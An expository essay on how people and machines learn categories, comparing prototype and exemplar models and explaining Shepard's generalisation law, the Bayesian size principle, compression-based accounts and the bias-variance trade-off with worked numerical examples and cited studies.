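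People seem to pick up a category's general pattern even when they are trying to remember individuals. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) asked 71 students to memorise which background scene went with each of eight cartoon animals. Nobody told them that four of the scenes were forests and four were mountains, or that the forest animals tended to look alike. In a surprise test, the students guessed the habitats of new animals about as well as people who had trained on classification. The prototype model fitted 58 per cent of the students best and the exemplar model 20 per cent. Houser and colleagues used a version of the exemplar formula without the exponent, so Nosofsky and Zaki's objection applies here too, and the true gap may be smaller.

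### Photographs

Cartoon animals and nonsense words differ in a few ways chosen by the experimenter, but photographs differ in many more, and nobody knows which features people use to compare them. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, therefore used features from computer vision. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 50 for each of 10,000 small photographs, in which people chose among ten categories such as bird, cat, ship and truck. They then described each photograph in five ways, including its raw pixels and the embeddings from two neural networks trained to classify images, and fitted prototype and exemplar models using each description.

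How the photographs were described mattered much more than the choice between prototype and exemplar models. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well with embeddings from the trained classifiers and poorly with pixels. For each description, the better prototype models did about as well as the best exemplar model, although the exemplar model used 1,000 stored photographs per category. A 2019 preprint of the study reported that prototype models did better, but the published version reported a rough tie.

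The successful prototype models combined each category's average with feature weights fitted to people's judgments. The most flexible version fitted separate weights for each category, so it could account for members of one category varying more than members of another. The simple version, which measured unweighted distance from the average, did worse.

One reason to be cautious about the tie is that training an image classifier pushes categories apart until simple boundaries can separate them, and averages work well on categories arranged this way. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found a similar tie with pixels, which had not been arranged this way. In their simulations, exemplar models did better on complicated categories when items had few features and there were many examples, but the two kinds of model did equally well when items had many features.

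Most experiments that favour exemplars have used items with few features. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes one from 1995 in which five people learned to sort circles that varied only in diameter and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. The boundary between the categories was highly irregular, but people learned it with enough training, and the exemplar model fitted their answers best. People may fall back on instances when no simple summary would work.

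### Networks trained on realistic problems

If the shift from prototype-like to exemplar-like answers is a sensible way of learning ordinary categories, a neural network trained on ordinary categories might show it too. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024). They asked Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic, to invent classification problems with different numbers of features, about 10,000 for each number. One problem was to tell healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein content. The researchers checked that the problems resembled real datasets, for example in how predictable the labels were and how many features mattered.

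Jagadish and colleagues then trained a small network on the problems. For each problem, it received a series of labelled examples and had to predict the label of the next one. After training, they froze the network's weights, so that it could learn a new category only from the examples it was given. They gave it Smith and Minda's 14 words, coded as numbers, and fitted the prototype and exemplar models to its answers.

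Like the students, the network became more exemplar-like with practice. A comparison network, trained on artificial problems in which a weighted sum of the features decided the label, did not. This suggests that the structure of everyday problems partly explains the shift. But the network learned much faster than people did. The exemplar model fitted the network's answers better than the prototype model did from the second block of 56 trials onwards, whereas the students stayed prototype-like for the first five blocks.

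Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) later reported the same result in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, alongside tests of other kinds of learning and decision making, 15 experiments in all. They describe the network as equally close to both models at first and then increasingly exemplar-like, so it matches the later part of the human pattern better than the early part. In a comparison of models on data from a repeat of Smith and Minda's experiment, the network gave the best account of about 32 per cent of participants, a modest lead over Nosofsky's exemplar model at 24 per cent, though other models better described most participants.

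At every step, the network could draw on all the examples it had already received in that problem, yet its answers still became more exemplar-like. The same change in people's answers therefore needn't mean that they first stored averages and later replaced them with instances.

### What remains in dispute

Neither theory fits all the evidence in its simplest form. Someone who kept only one average per category could not learn that wysezo belongs with gafuzi, and would have no reason to do better on a studied Febble than on an equally typical new one. Stored instances can account for nearly all the answers people give, but they less easily explain the prototype signals in the brain. The best-fitting model also depends on the material. Instance models do well when categories are small, confusing and often repeated, and prototype models do at least as well when members cluster around a centre.

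Experiments have not settled whether people form a summary in advance or only when they need it. Taylor and colleagues set out several possibilities. The brain might merge related events as they happen, when a new event brings an older one to mind. It might merge them later, during rest or sleep. Or it might keep the memories separate and combine them only when a question arises. In one version of this last idea, the combined result passes back into the hippocampus and becomes a memory itself, so a learner would start with only instances and acquire a prototype by using them. Bowman and colleagues measured their prototype signals while people were classifying animals, so the signals could have come from either a stored average or one computed on the spot.

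## How can a few examples be enough?

A learner who has stored an average, a set of instances or both still has to decide how far the category extends beyond them, and examples alone can't settle this. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could refer to dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things, Max alone, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Hearing other dogs called "dog" would rule out some of these meanings, but countless others would always fit.

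Suppose the child with three dogs assumes nothing, and treats every possible collection of things as an equally likely meaning of "dog". For any new thing, exactly half of the collections that contain her three dogs also contain that thing, so the shaggy animal and a lorry each have an even chance of being a dog. She can learn about new cases only if she starts out believing that some collections are more likely than others.

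Children behave as if they start with such beliefs. Xu and Tenenbaum describe experiments in which three-year-olds learned a made-up word such as "fep" for a German shepherd and extended it to a poodle rather than a bone. Two-year-olds extended new names to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, size or texture. In 1978 Carey and Bartlett had an adult ask children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one" when one tray was blue and the other olive green. Many children worked out from one or two requests that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half still remembered this roughly five weeks later.

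### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard asked how a learner with a single example should judge a new case. Suppose the child knows only the Labrador, which is 55 centimetres tall at the shoulder, and assumes that dogs come in some unbroken range of heights. She doesn't know how wide the range is or where in it the Labrador falls. If the range has width s and includes the Labrador, the chance that it also includes an animal d centimetres taller is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. To get an overall answer, she averages over all the widths she considers possible:

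g(d) = Σ p(s) × (1 − d/s), over every width s greater than d,

where p(s) is how probable she thinks each width is, given that the Labrador is a dog. If she thinks that 10, 20 and 40 centimetres are equally probable, she gets these chances:

| Difference in height | Width 10 | Width 20 | Width 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
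| 20 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

For each width, the chance falls in a straight line to zero, but the lines reach zero at different distances. Their average therefore drops steeply at first and then flattens out. With a smooth spread of widths the curve can be exactly exponential. Take p(s) = (s/σ²) × exp(−s/σ), which favours middling widths and has an average of 2σ. Multiplying it by (1 − d/s) gives ((s − d)/σ²) × exp(−s/σ), and adding this up over all widths greater than d gives

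g(d) = exp(−d/σ).

This has the same form as the similarity formula in Nosofsky's exemplar model, with c equal to 1/σ. Nosofsky assumed the exponential curve, and Shepard's argument gives a reason for it. On this reading, a learner who expects narrow categories should have a large c and generalise less.

Shepard showed that the curve keeps roughly this shape for many beliefs about width, provided those beliefs don't depend on where the range lies. He proposed it as a universal law, and found approximately exponential curves in experiments with both people and animals. Distance in the law is psychological, since a centimetre may matter more between two small dogs than between two large ones. Researchers estimate it from which items people confuse or judge similar. Alvarez, in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, reports the same pattern when people aren't given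 any categories. People made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that they gave two objects the same name fell exponentially as the objects became less alike.

### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues extended Shepard's argument to several examples, and to categories that aren't ranges. Their learner considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a collection of things that the concept might cover. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the learner sees the examples X:

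p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h).

The *prior*, p(h), is how probable the learner thought h was before seeing the examples. The *likelihood*, p(X | h), is how probable these particular examples would be if h were true. The chance that a new thing belongs to the concept is the sum of the probabilities, given the examples, of all the hypotheses that include it.

The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. If someone drew n examples at random from the concept, then

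p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ,

as long as h contains them all. This is the *size principle*: among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain probability, and they gain more with each example.

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* tests the idea with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few accepted numbers, chosen at random, and guesses which others it accepts. If the examples are 60, 80 and 10, they fit both "multiples of 10", which covers 10 numbers, and "even numbers", which covers 50. The chance of drawing any particular example is 1 in 10 if the rule is "multiples of 10" and 1 in 50 if it is "even numbers". Each example therefore favours "multiples of 10" by a factor of 5, and three examples favour it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A player who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as probable would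 still end up preferring "multiples of 10" by 12.5 to 1.

The player's guesses about other numbers also change. If she considers only four hypotheses and thinks them equally probable at the start, their probabilities are:

| Hypothesis | Size | After 60 | After 60, 80 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
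| All numbers up to 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

After one example, 35 has a 0.33 chance of belonging (from "multiples of 5" and "all numbers") and 42 has a 0.17 chance. After three examples, the chances fall to 0.11 and 0.008. All four hypotheses are still possible, but one now has most of the probability, so the player generalises almost as if she had found a rule.

The size principle isn't enough without a good prior. The collection of just 60, 80 and 10 is so small that its likelihood is about 37 times that of "multiples of 10". The player prefers "multiples of 10" only because she considered such an arbitrary collection very improbable from the start. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every collection the same prior would always favour the one containing just the examples, and so would never generalise.

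Tenenbaum had eight people rate how likely various numbers were to belong to the same set as the examples. Given only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for 8 than for 9 and for 17 than for 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers and became doubtful two or three steps beyond the examples. The Bayesian model, which had 5,083 hypotheses, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, and a version that always chose the smallest fitting hypothesis for 47 per cent. The sample was small, but one calculation produced both the rule-like answers and the similarity-like ones.

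The size principle applies to ranges too. Say the child's terrier, spaniel and Labrador are 30, 40 and 55 centimetres tall, and the shaggy animal is 75. A range from 30 to 75 is 1.8 times as wide as one from 30 to 55, so the three dogs' heights are about 6 times as likely under the narrower range. With ten dogs between 30 and 55 centimetres, the factor is about 357. If the three dogs had all been between 50 and 55 centimetres, the wider range would be five times as wide as the narrower one, and the factor would be 125. A learner should therefore be more reluctant to generalise beyond examples that are numerous or closely bunched.

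Exemplar models predict something different, because every extra dog in memory adds to the shaggy animal's summed similarity to dogs. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that leading models of categorisation and of generalisation make qualitatively different predictions. The size principle also has less support than Shepard's law. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, called the case for giving it similar law-like status "far from conclusive".

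### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle with words. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke another language and wanted help picking out objects. The students saw one or three photographs with a made-up name, such as "fep", and chose the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Three Dalmatians, like one, fit the meanings "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

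After a single example, such as one Dalmatian, students chose 76 per cent of the other items from the same everyday category (the other dogs). After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16 per cent. After three different dogs they chose 91 per cent of the other dogs, and after three different animals they chose 87 per cent of the remaining animals. These figures are averages across the animal trials and matching trials with peppers and trucks.

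Three- and four-year-olds did the same task with toys. They chose 31 per cent of the items from the everyday category after one example and 13 per cent after three of the same kind. Those who saw three examples had also heard the word three times, so in another experiment the researchers named the single toy three times. The children still chose 40 per cent after one example and 6 per cent after three. They seemed to respond to the number of examples rather than the number of times they heard the word. They were also much less likely than the students to extend a word from one example to the whole everyday category, so people may acquire this habit as they learn how others use words.

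In *Learning Words in Space and Time* (2011), Spencer, Perone and colleagues challenged the finding. They suspected that people narrowed the meaning because they could compare three Dalmatians side by side and notice what the dogs shared. When the researchers showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, people instead generalised more widely from three than from one.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each to find out why the results differed. They reproduced both results, including the reversal, and found that the order of the trials was the deciding factor. Xu and Tenenbaum had started their students on the one-example trials, whereas Spencer and colleagues had started with the three-example trials. People who had already seen three peppers with one name tended to interpret the name of a single pepper narrowly too. When the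 one-example trials came first, the effect was large even if the examples appeared one at a time.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the data from these 12 experiments and found that timing matters too. In the trials that people did first, three examples led to narrower meanings than one, and examples shown together led to narrower meanings than examples shown in sequence. The size principle doesn't explain the effect of timing, because the same three Dalmatians have the same likelihood whether they are shown together or in sequence. Caplan also points out that Spencer and colleagues found no significant difference between three examples in sequence and six, although the principle implies that doubling the number should greatly strengthen the preference for the narrow meaning.

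In Caplan's own model, the learner builds one meaning from the features she notices rather than comparing a large set of hypotheses. Features that several objects share make a stronger impression when she sees the objects together. This model also produces narrower meanings from three Dalmatians than from one. The shift is well established, at least when the one-example trials come first, but since both models produce it, it isn't strong evidence that people calculate anything like (1/size)ⁿ. Xu and Tenenbaum didn't claim that they do. Their theory describes what a good inference would be and leaves open how the mind arrives at it.

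### Examples that nobody drew at random

The factor of 125 in the number game depends on the program drawing its examples at random from the concept. Suppose instead that the concept is "even numbers" and a friend gives the examples, but mentions only multiples of 10 because they are easy to say. Each example would have a 1 in 10 chance whether the concept was "even numbers" or "multiples of 10", so 60, 80 and 10 would favour neither. A player who still assumed random draws would overestimate the odds of "multiples of 10" by a factor of 125. After ten examples, the factor would be nearly ten million, so more examples would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

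If the player thinks each example is equally likely to be a random draw or a convenient round number, its chance under "even numbers" is 0.06, halfway between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10. Three examples then favour "multiples of 10" by a factor of less than 5, compared with 125 if the player is sure the draws are random.

People seem to take account of where examples come from. Lewis and Frank cite earlier experiments in which learners narrowed a word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples. This makes sense, because a child who picks out three Dalmatians herself, and hears that each is a fep, learns nothing about the word from the fact that all three are Dalmatians. But learners often can't tell how their examples were selected. A child on a street where everyone keeps terriers may conclude that dogs are small, and similar errors about people can lead to false stereotypes.

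### Machines with one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues used handwritten characters to compare how well machines and people learn from a single example. Their dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. In the usual classification task, a machine sees one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and has to match a new drawing to one of them, so guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The challenge also includes drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters.

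Zou and Kurtz (2024) explain in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* that Lake's program built up a stock of pen strokes from recordings of people drawing other characters. It then treated each unfamiliar character as a new combination of strokes, and made errors on only 3.3 per cent of the 20-way classifications. Like the Bayesian learner, the program could learn well from one example because it already had information about what characters are like.

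Neural networks did poorly on Omniglot at first, but by 2024 Zou and Kurtz considered them close to optimal at one-shot classification. Many of these networks are first trained on other characters, including those that compare a new image with the average embedding of each class. To test how well a program could do without such training, Zou and Kurtz wrote one that uses only a single drawing of each character. It describes the drawing as ten overlapping blobs of ink and measures how well two characters overlap. When choosing among 20 characters, it was right 84 per cent of the time if they came from any alphabet and 71 per cent if they all came from the same one. The program still has some built-in assumptions, since it tolerates small shifts and tries rotating the character.

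Geometry was harder for an earlier generation of vision models. For *Geoclidean*, Hsu, Wu and Goodman (2022) wrote a program that draws endless variations on a geometric concept, such as equilateral triangles of every size and orientation. They used 37 concepts, 17 from the first book of Euclid's *Elements* and 20 made up from lines, circles and triangles. For each concept, 30 people saw five examples of a "wug" and judged whether each of 15 other figures was also a wug. Ten of the 15 were not, because they broke at least one of the concept's rules.

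People were right 91 per cent of the time on average. Given five equilateral triangles as examples, they almost always rejected triangles with unequal sides, even though the examples also fitted the broader concept of a triangle. The size principle supports this inference. People had more trouble with some figures made of circles, and they were right only 77 per cent of the time with right-angled triangles.

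Hsu and colleagues tested four image classifiers, published between 2014 and 2020 and trained on ordinary photographs. For each concept, they averaged a classifier's embeddings of the five examples and accepted a new figure if its embedding was close enough to the average. Accuracy was between 53 and 70 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, even though the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best results. The classifiers had no training on geometric figures, and an average of five embeddings doesn't record which properties all five figures share exactly. The scores therefore apply to those classifiers used in that way, not to the models of 2025 and 2026.

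## What does a compressed concept save, and what does it lose?

Rate and distortion, which measure what compression saves and what it loses, come from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### Three ways to remember eight sizes

Suppose a learner wants to remember the sizes of eight things: 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 101. She could keep one average for all eight, keep the average of the seven small ones and store 101 as an exception, or keep all eight sizes.

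The *rate* of each method is the average number of bits she needs to record which stored size goes with each thing. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The *distortion* here is the average squared difference between the true sizes and the ones she rebuilds from her records.

If she stores only the average size, 24, she uses it for everything and has nothing to record about each thing, so the rate is 0 bits. But none of the eight things is close to 24. The squared errors range from 8² for the thing of size 16 to 77² for the big one, and average 850.5.

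When she uses a group and an exception, she rebuilds the seven small things as 13 and the big one as 101, and the distortion falls to 3.5. In the most efficient code, something that happens with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so more common things get shorter codes. A small thing has a probability of 7/8 and takes 0.19 bits, while the big one has a probability of 1/8 and takes 3. The average is 0.54 bits, which she can approach by coding many things together.

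Storing every size means picking one of eight equally likely records, which takes 3 bits and leaves no error. To compare the methods, she needs to decide how many bits an improvement in accuracy is worth:

cost = rate + β × distortion,

where β is the number of bits she would spend to reduce the distortion by one.

| What she keeps | Rate | Distortion | Cost if β = 0.0001 | Cost if β = 0.1 | Cost if β = 1 |
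|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 0 | 850.5 | **0.09** | 85.05 | 850.5 |
| Seven as a group, one exception | 0.54 | 3.5 | 0.54 | **0.89** | 4.04 |
| All eight sizes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Of the three methods, the single average has the lowest score when β is below about 0.0006, and storing everything has the lowest when β is above about 0.7. The group with an exception has the lowest score in between, a range over which β grows more than a thousandfold. Another grouping can do better than all three. At β = 1, splitting the small things into 10 to 12 and 13 to 16 scores 2.28, lower than any method in the table. As accuracy becomes more valuable, the best concept divides into more parts.

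The best summary also depends on how the learner measures error. If she used absolute differences instead of squared ones, the best single number would be any number from 13 to 14, with an average error of 12.5, compared with 19.25 for 24. Squaring gives large errors more weight, which pulls the summary towards the exception.

### Prototypes from a trade-off

Shannon proved that any code needs a minimum rate to achieve a given level of distortion. Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, illustrates this with a fair coin. Recording each toss exactly takes 1 bit, while recording nothing and always guessing heads is wrong half the time. With half a bit per toss, the best code is wrong 11 per cent of the time.

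Features that tend to occur together can be recorded in far fewer bits than independent ones. Martínez imagines things with nine yes-or-no features, such as having wings or feathers, that depend on one hidden fact. We can take the hidden fact to be whether the thing is a bird. Each feature matches it 95 per cent of the time. Recording the nine answers separately would take 9 bits, but a code that uses the overlap between them can record all nine exactly in about 3.6. A single bit, recording whether a thing has more than half of the features, is enough to get about 95 per cent of the answers right.

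The best way to rebuild a thing from that one bit is to give it all nine features or none, so the most efficient one-bit code contains a prototype of a bird, though Martínez did not assume one in advance. This result expresses mathematically Rosch's idea that categories should provide the most information for the least effort.

A different measure of error can lead to categories without a useful prototype. Martínez gives the example of golf, where what matters about a ball's position may be its distance from the hole. The best categories are then rings around the hole. If the balls are spread evenly around a ring, their average position is the hole, where none of them lies.

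### The length of a description

The rate leaves out the cost of storing the summaries themselves. Writing down a whole number up to 127 takes 7 bits, so one stored size takes 7 bits, two take 14 and eight take 56. The principle of *minimum description length* counts this cost as well. On this principle, a learner with examples X should choose the hypothesis h that minimises

L(h) + L(X | h),

where L(h) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(X | h) is the number it takes to describe the examples once she knows the hypothesis.

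An efficient code gives something of probability p a length of log₂(1/p), so minimising this sum is the same as maximising p(h) × p(X | h), which is what the Bayesian learner in the number game does. If the player knows that 60, 80 and 10 are multiples of 10, she needs about 10 bits to describe them, compared with about 17 if she knows only that they are even. She should therefore prefer "multiples of 10" unless that rule takes at least 7 more bits to state than "even numbers".

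Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, used description length to explain why some concepts are harder to learn than others. He started from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. Three features with two values each give eight possible cards, and any category of four cards has one of six logical forms. The table shows four of these forms, using cards that are red or green, triangles or circles, and large or small. A rule's length is the total number of times features appear in it.

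| Cards in the category | Shortest rule | Length |
|---|---|---|
| All the red cards | red | 1 |
| Red triangles and green circles | (red and triangle) or (green and circle) | 4 |
| Red cards except the large triangle, plus the large green triangle | (red and not both triangle and large) or (green and triangle and large) | 6 |
| Large red circle, small red triangle, small green circle, large green triangle | red and ((large and circle) or (small and triangle)), or green and ((small and circle) or (large and triangle)) | 10 |

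The two remaining forms also have a length of 6. A plain list of the four cards would contain 12 features. People in the 1961 study found the form of length 1 easiest, followed by the form of length 4, the three of length 6, and the form of length 10.

Feldman extended the test to 41 logical forms with three or four features. He showed 215 people pictures of amoebas, already sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then judged the amoebas one at a time. People made more errors when the shortest rule was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

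The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. Feldman's rules use only "and", "or" and "not". Someone who can count could describe the hardest category more briefly, as the cards with an even number of the features red, triangle and large. Since people find that category hard, counting features this way may not come naturally to them, which we could not work out from logic alone.

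Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, applied description length to features that vary by degree. Fourteen people played games in which they distinguished allied spaceships from enemy ones by the sizes of two parts. The theory gave a good account of how well people learned both simple and highly irregular categories.

### Compression for a purpose

A learner may not care about rebuilding every feature of a thing. She may only want to predict something else, such as whether an animal bites. The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes the best compression for such a purpose. It relies on *mutual information*, the average number of bits that learning one fact saves in describing another. If half of all things are birds, and wings occur in 95 per cent of birds and 5 per cent of other things, someone who knows nothing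 else needs 1 bit to say whether a thing has wings. Someone who knows whether it is a bird needs only 0.29. The mutual information is the difference, 0.71 bits. For a thing X, a compressed concept C and a fact Y to predict, the learner minimises

I(X; C) − β × I(C; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is the rate and the second rewards useful predictions.

In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the bottleneck to colour names. A colour word is a compressed description, because a listener who hears "blue" still has to guess the shade. A language with more colour words can let listeners guess better, but each word then carries more bits. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, describe human colour naming as covering a wide range of near-optimal trade-offs. This doesn't show that any one speaker works out an efficient code, because many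 speakers shaped these vocabularies over generations. To study how such vocabularies could arise, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, had people in the laboratory learn artificial languages passed on by earlier learners. They concluded that a drive towards efficient compression shapes the languages during this process.

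Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, extended the method to the experiments on prototypes and exemplars. Their measure of distortion combines the error in reconstructing an item's features with the error in predicting its label. When β is 0, the best solution is a single concept that averages all the items. As β grows, this concept splits into several, until each item has its own. At intermediate values, the probability of assigning an item to a concept falls exponentially with the distortion, much as similarity falls with distance in Nosofsky's exemplar model.

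With two adjustable numbers, the model explained 93 per cent of the variation in people's answers to a version of Medin and Schaffer's nine-item task. It explained 82 per cent for ellipses that varied in brightness and width, compared with over 99 per cent for older models with more adjustable numbers. The best fits had intermediate values of β, so people seemed to store more than one average but less than every case. But the researchers tried three ways of applying the stored concepts to an item, and a different one fitted best in each experiment. The model also wrongly predicted that the red triangles and green circles would be no easier to learn than the categories whose rules have a length of 6.

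### Fewer errors on new cases

Compressing a concept into a simple summary saves memory. When a learner has seen few cases, the summary can also predict new ones better than a detailed record.

Suppose male and female terriers differ in average height by 3 centimetres, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 centimetres. A child has seen n dogs of each sex and wants to predict the height of the next male. She can use the average of the males alone, or one average for all the terriers. The expected squared errors are

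separate averages: 5² + 5²/n

one average: 5² + 5²/(2n) + 1.5².

The first term is the same in both, because individual dogs always vary. The second, which statisticians call *variance*, is error from the luck of which dogs she saw. It is smaller for the single average because that average uses twice as many dogs. The last term, the square of half the difference between the sexes, is *bias*, the error that comes from using too simple a summary.

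| Dogs seen of each sex | Separate averages | One average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | **33.5** |
| 10 | **27.5** | 28.5 |
| 50 | **25.5** | 27.5 |

Until the child has seen six dogs of each sex, she is more accurate if she ignores a real difference between males and females. After that, ignoring it makes her less accurate, and seeing more dogs does not remove the resulting bias.

Briscoe and Feldman (2011), in *Conceptual complexity and the bias/variance tradeoff*, placed the two classic models at opposite ends of this scale. A prototype model has high bias because it assumes that every category clusters around one centre. An exemplar model has high variance. It can fit almost any set of cases, including their accidental features, so it may generalise poorly.

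An earlier version of the work, *Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2006), describes an experiment in which 13 students learned to tell pirate ships from friendly ones by a black rectangle and a sword on their flags. When plotted by the width of the rectangle and the angle of the sword, the pirates' flags formed between one and five separate clusters. Students did worse as the number of clusters grew. With two or three clusters, they learned better than the prototype model could. With four or five, the exemplar model learned better than the students when the researchers set it to learn as well as possible. With only one cluster, the two models fitted the students' performance about equally well, which may be one reason the dispute over the models lasted so long.

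In the 2011 paper, people again fell between the two extremes. A model that adjusted its complexity to suit the cases fitted people's behaviour better than typical prototype and exemplar models. The best balance also depends on how harmful errors are. *Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off* (Bear and Cushman, 2020) shows that simpler, more biased models do better when large errors are especially harmful.

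### When labels come late

Summaries may also help a learner who sees many things before anyone names them. A child who has sorted the animals in her street into two groups needs to hear "dog" and "cat" only once or twice. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a neural network that compresses each image into a short embedding and rebuilds the image from it. In one version, they built in the assumption that the embeddings cluster around a limited number of prototypes, which the network learned without labels. They used labels only afterwards, classifying each image by the labelled images with the nearest embeddings.

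On handwritten digits, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with 20 prototypes and 94.2 per cent with none. With only 10 prototypes, some digits had none of their own and most of the advantage disappeared. When the researchers added noise that blurred the digits into one another, using 20 prototypes could reduce accuracy. At one noise level, accuracy was 68 per cent with them and 80 per cent without.

Photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a similar result. With 100 prototypes, the gain was small at first (42.0 against 41.3 per cent), but it grew after the researchers removed the four kinds that people confuse most (56.7 against 51.7 per cent). A network may also form groups that don't match the labels, for example by sorting photographs by background colour. So prototypes help when the groups in the data match the categories that people later name. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the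 number of labels, so their results don't show how few a learner needs.

### A tree built from mutual information

MacLellan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that people form the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of things. In their program, Cobweb, each case enters at the top of a tree of categories and moves down. At each branch, the program evaluates putting the case in an existing category, starting a new one, merging the two categories most like the case, or splitting one into its parts. It uses whichever option gives the most mutual information across all the cases so far.

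The program reproduced the main results of three experiments, which used the Hayes-Roths' club members, Medin and Schaffer's cards, and Smith and Minda's nonsense words. For Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence ratings, compared with 0.91 for Anderson's rational model. With the nonsense words, it first put the exceptions in the wrong category and later learned them, as people did.

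That shift depends on a setting called *smoothing*, which adds imaginary cases to each category so that a few real ones don't lead to strong predictions. If a category contains a single red card and the program adds 0.1 imaginary red cards and 0.1 green ones, it gives the next card a 92 per cent chance of being red. If it adds two of each, the chance is 60 per cent, and the category needs 12 red cards to reach 88 per cent. With strong smoothing, therefore, a rare exception can't stand out until it has appeared many times.

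MacLellan and colleagues used a smoothing value of 2 for the nonsense words, 0.1 for the cards and 1 for the clubs. With the nonsense words, any value below 0.6 led the program to classify the exceptions correctly from the first stage. The program can therefore produce the human pattern but doesn't predict when the pattern should appear. The researchers have not yet tested whether the result depends on the tree, on mutual information or on both. Martínez offers another explanation of the shift, in which the learner's rate rises with practice and the best set of concepts changes with it.

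### What goes first

Efficient compression first discards the information whose loss adds least to the error. In the example of the eight sizes, lowering β from a high value removes the differences among the seven small things long before it removes the exception. Variation within a category is usually lost first. A learner who keeps only the number 13 would reconstruct all seven small things as identical. She could keep a second number for how widely they vary, but she still wouldn't know the size of each one.

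Rare members are lost next, unless they are very unusual. If the exception had been 18 instead of 101, storing it separately would stop being worthwhile at a β of about 0.2, roughly 300 times higher than for 101. A rare member also matters less to the average error than a common one. Suppose there were 100 things of each size from 10 to 16 and still only one of size 101. A single average would be about 13.1 and the distortion would fall from 850.5 to about 15, but the learner's estimate for the big thing would be even worse.

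Whether exceptions survive also depends on the method. Zubek and Kuncheva describe two ways to reduce the number of cases stored by a program that gives each new case the label of its nearest stored case. Peter Hart's method, published in 1968, starts with a single case and adds only those that the stored cases would misclassify, so it tends to keep exceptions and cases near the boundary. Dennis Wilson's method, published in 1972, deletes every case whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label, which removes exceptions along with errors and leaves smoother boundaries.

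An average also loses the links between features. The red triangles and green circles are, on average, half red and half triangular, but so are the red circles and green triangles outside the category, so someone who stored only the averages couldn't tell the two groups apart. In the earlier example of spoons, if half are large and wooden and the other half small and steel, a single average loses the link between size and material, which is worth one bit. Cobweb treats the features within each category as unrelated, so it can record such a link only by dividing the category.

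These losses can combine when a learner meets one group of people less often than another. *An information bottleneck view of social stereotype use* (Taylor-Davies and Quillien, 2025) simulated an observer who predicts which fruit people will choose from their group and their past choices. When the observer could store little and differences between groups were much larger than differences within them, the best code kept mainly the group label, because the label took less memory than a person's past choices.

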